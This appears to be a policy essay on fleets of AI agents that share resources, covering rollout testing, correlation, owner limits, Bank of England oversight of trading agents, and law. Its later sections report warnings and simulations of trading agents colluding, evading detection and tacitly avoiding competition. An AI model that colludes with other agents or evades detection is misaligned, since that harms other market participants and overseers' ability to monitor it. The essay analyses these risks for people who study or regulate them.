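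Operators can also use the first stages to predict the result of a full release. The fleet's total cost is 5,400 without the bridge and 5,360 with either two or four agents on it, so the first pair of agents changes the total by −40 and the second pair by 0. If each further pair adds 40 more than the pair before, the total with all 18 agents is 6,480, or 360 each, which exactly matches the actual cost of a full release.

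The prediction is exact only because delays on this network rise linearly with load. Early stages would give much less warning of trouble in a service that slows abruptly near capacity, so the later stages should grow in small steps. Real measurements are noisy, so a change of 2.2 in an average of 300 would be easy to miss. It helps to decide before the test what result would stop the rollout, because the agents with the new tool will look successful throughout.

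Rather than opening the bridge to everyone or closing it, the operator could let four agents use it at a time and rotate access, so that each agent has it in four of every 18 rounds. Each agent would then pay about 297.8 on average, which is slightly less than before the bridge existed, and no toll would be needed.

Average costs can hide large swings, so the operator should also measure how correlated the agents' choices are. For this it needs only the number of agents on each route in each round. If 18 agents chose independently between two equally good routes, the number on one route would have a variance of 18 × ½ × ½ = 4.5. In the example of GPT-4o agents from Goodyear and colleagues, 13, 1 and 14 agents took the lower route in the first three rounds. Those numbers differ from an even nine by 4, 8 and 5, so the average squared difference is 35, almost eight times 4.5. Dividing 18 by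 that ratio gives an effective number of about 2.3 agents. (Three rounds are too few for a reliable estimate, but an operator would have thousands.)

The correlation in this example is about 0.4. In a pilot with two agents, it would make the variance only 1.4 times as large as with independent agents, an increase too small to notice. In a fleet of a thousand, the same correlation would make the variance about 400 times as large. A pilot can therefore help the operator estimate the correlation, but the operator has to calculate its effect on the whole fleet.

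Each stage has to last long enough for agents to adapt. In Rapoport and colleagues' experiment, the number of people on the bridge was still rising slowly after many rounds. A stage should also include the busiest hours. GitHub's shorter settings timer worked all weekend, then contributed to an outage on Monday. An operator with several separate copies of a resource can make the new tool available to every agent on some copies and to none on the others, then compare the copies, as GitHub could with its server clusters.

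A change that passed the test can also become harmful as the fleet grows, just as the bridge helps a fleet of ten but harms one of 21. So an operator needs to repeat the test when the fleet grows substantially, and probably when the model changes too. An operator that has to withdraw a tool should do so gradually, because taking it from a thousand agents at once sends them all to the alternatives together.

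### Limits and identities on shared platforms

A platform that limits each agent separately gives owners a reason to run more agents. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a minute and divides them equally among active agents. If two owners run ten agents each, each owner gets 500 requests. If one starts another 20 agents, it gets 750 and the other gets 250. The second owner can restore its share by doing the same, but then both are paying for 30 agents to get what they had with ten.

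A limit for each owner removes this incentive, but the platform has to know who owns each agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in an interaction, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. To enforce a limit on owners, the platform would need identifiers that include a verified owner, or one company could pose as thirty. If the identifiers also included the model, the platform could check whether a surge came from many copies of one model or from many different models.

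Banks need similar information for other reasons. They will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

Identifiers would help with measurement, but someone still has to test what the agents do together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will interact. It divides the possible failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, meaning unwanted cooperation. A fleet can suffer from any of the three. The compiler agents that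 overwrote one another's fixes were an example of miscoordination, while customers' assistants competing for one rate limit are closer to conflict.

### What financial regulators can see

Official thinking about fleets is most developed in finance. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026), then the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same prompts or triggers. She said the question was now also whether the financial system could observe and contain the resulting behaviour, not only whether firms could use models well.

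Most of the danger is still in the future. According to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, trading firms use the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, 80% of firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions under human control. Business Quarter reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These shares of firms don't show how much money the agents handle.

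Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a 2024 speech that trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection or make markets more volatile (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he repeated his concerns about collusion and volatility and said agents could also threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In its assessment that month, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, so his warning does not mean the Bank now sees a systemic risk in today's trading.

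But the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and their interactions.

Regulators have trouble seeing these dynamics. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, proposed direct and proxy indicators for monitoring AI adoption and studied financial firms' reliance on a few critical suppliers. It also told the G20 that market correlations were among the hardest risks to monitor, because data are limited and firms' use of AI is not transparent, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

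Counting suppliers is easier than measuring correlation, and it shows how many firms would lose service if one supplier failed. But it is a poor guide to whether their agents would sell at the same time, because models from different companies can be highly correlated, and agents on different models can share a risk rule.

A regulator could instead ask firms to run their agents through the same imaginary crisis. The Bank already runs simulations with several rounds, in which firms respond to a shock and then to one another's responses. Suppose that after a 3% fall in bond prices, the agents at each of ten firms would together sell £1 billion of bonds, and every £1 billion sold lowers prices by another 0.3 percentage points. A firm that tested only its own agents would find a total fall of 3.3%. The regulator would add up all ten firms' sales and find a fall of 6%, and in the second round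 each firm would have to show how its agents would respond to that larger fall. No firm would need to reveal its model or see its rivals' answers.

The Bank of England is also studying herding more directly through *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will put language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to find out what makes their decisions more or less correlated. The BIS also plans to examine what happens under stress and to test interventions.

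Automatic risk rules caused most of the market-wide selling by Kohli's advisers, whatever the advisers' opinions. If the simulated language models only choose portfolios, without the limits on losses and volatility that real funds have, the project could find a lot of herding in individual shares but miss the greater danger to the market. It would be useful to run the same agents with and without those limits, and with limits that take effect all at once or at different times.

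### Stopping agents in a crisis

Breeden raised the possibility of a guardrail, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A switch that stopped only the AI agents, rather than everyone, would itself make them all change their behaviour at once. It would remove buyers as well as sellers, including programs that absorb some of the selling, as some did in the 2010 flash crash.

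The Bank is also considering a change to the agents' goals. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden (2026) wrote that the work on simulations could explore how agents' objectives should take account of public policy. In principle this resembles the charge that Wolpert and Tumer designed, which made each router's agent count the delays it caused. But their agents had no clients, whereas a trading agent that holds back during a crash may protect other investors at its own client's expense. A firm that adopted such an objective alone could lose money to its competitors, so all firms would probably have to adopt it, or a regulator would have to reward those that did.

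### What the law requires

None of the main rules in finance clearly requires agents from different firms to be tested together. Britain regulates AI in finance mostly through rules that apply to any technology. Breeden said these rules were not built with autonomous agents in mind, and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. The FSB has drawn up 12 practices for responsible adoption, covering management oversight, model governance, testing and incidents, but a firm could follow all of them and still not know what its competitors' agents would do in a crisis.

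A 2017 EU regulation requires algorithmic trading firms to run a kind of load test each year, checking that their systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. Each firm tests only its own systems, so the tests would not reveal that ten firms were about to sell the same bonds.

Britain also has a regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to bring the major AI and cloud companies into it by the end of 2026. When Breeden wrote to the committee in April, the Treasury had not designated any company. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). A minister said the government expected to make its first decisions that year.

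Designation would help with only part of the problem, though, because the regime is about services that fail or suffer disruption. A model can advise a hundred firms to sell on the same morning without its service failing.

General laws on AI leave a similar gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. It also requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems. A regulator could interpret either provision as a reason to test agents in groups, but neither specifies a test in which many copies share a resource.

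California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from particular kinds of incident, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. A fleet that only congested a service would not normally meet that definition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks with a similar focus, and set most of their thresholds by what a model can do, such as help make a biological weapon, not by how many copies will use the same service.

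### Would compulsory diversity mean worse models?

Regulators worried about monoculture could easily do more harm than good by requiring firms to use more than one model. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 jobs a day on a model that fails 2% of them, and the next best model fails 6%. Requiring the operator to split the jobs evenly between the two would add 20 failures a day, or 7,300 a year.

The diversity rule is meant to help when a model breaks down completely. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 jobs a day and each model breaks down on one day a year. With one model, the operator loses 1,000 jobs on one day. With two, it loses about 500 on each of two days. The total loss is about the same, but it is spread over two days. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if losing 1,000 jobs at once is much worse than losing 500 twice. That may well be true of payments or emergency services, but not of most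 coding tasks.

Keeping the second model on standby would avoid the daily cost. The operator would also have to test the switch to it, since a thousand agents switching at once could overload the standby model.

The evidence does not justify a general rule on diversity. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, the benefit of the latest models' accuracy outweighed the harm from their greater correlation. Kohli's most effective measure against extreme selling was to vary advisers' risk settings, which does not require anyone to use a worse model.

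### Could shared monitoring help firms collude?

Information about all the fleets in a market would be valuable to the firms that run them. If two firms report their planned sales and receive the total, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With ten firms, each learns only the combined total of the other nine, but could still use it to decide when to sell ahead of them. Detailed records might also reveal trading strategies or customers' data. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that making agents more visible could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

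Collusion is also a risk. The simulated speculators that Dou and colleagues studied learned to hold back from competing by observing prices alone. If they could also see one another's trades, they could more easily notice and punish any speculator that started to compete.

These are reasons to limit who sees the information, but not to avoid collecting it. Publishing live totals could also cause the herding it was meant to detect, because every agent would see the same number at once, as the agents in the server experiment did. A regulator could keep the totals to itself and act only when they crossed a limit, or publish them long after they could affect trading. If nobody trusts a regulator with the exact figures, another option is Kohli's proposal to add random noise to a combined total.

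### Are existing limits enough?

Others might object that services already limit requests, exchanges halt trading and lenders limit borrowing. Oezcan (2025), in slides for a seminar on the FSB's work, stated that existing frameworks address many of AI's vulnerabilities, but that data gaps mean more work is needed. In the simulated freight market, limited space on each carrier was the main reason agents stopped crowding onto the favourites, which gives this view some support. New rules also have costs, and few financial firms have given agents broad autonomy so far.

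Capacity limits protect a resource well, but they do not always protect the agents that use it. The shippers' net benefit halved while the freight market was correcting itself. On Braess's network, no link ever reaches a limit, yet adding the bridge leaves each of the 18 agents 60 worse off. A limit can also cause a failure if its resets or refusals make agents act together. In August 2007, limits on borrowing forced the quantitative funds to sell.

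The case for new law is weak when a fleet has one owner, because the owner suffers most of the harm from the fleet's congestion and can already run a staged test. The case is stronger when the harm falls on people outside the fleet, as in a market crash, because an operator's test of its own agents would not measure that harm.
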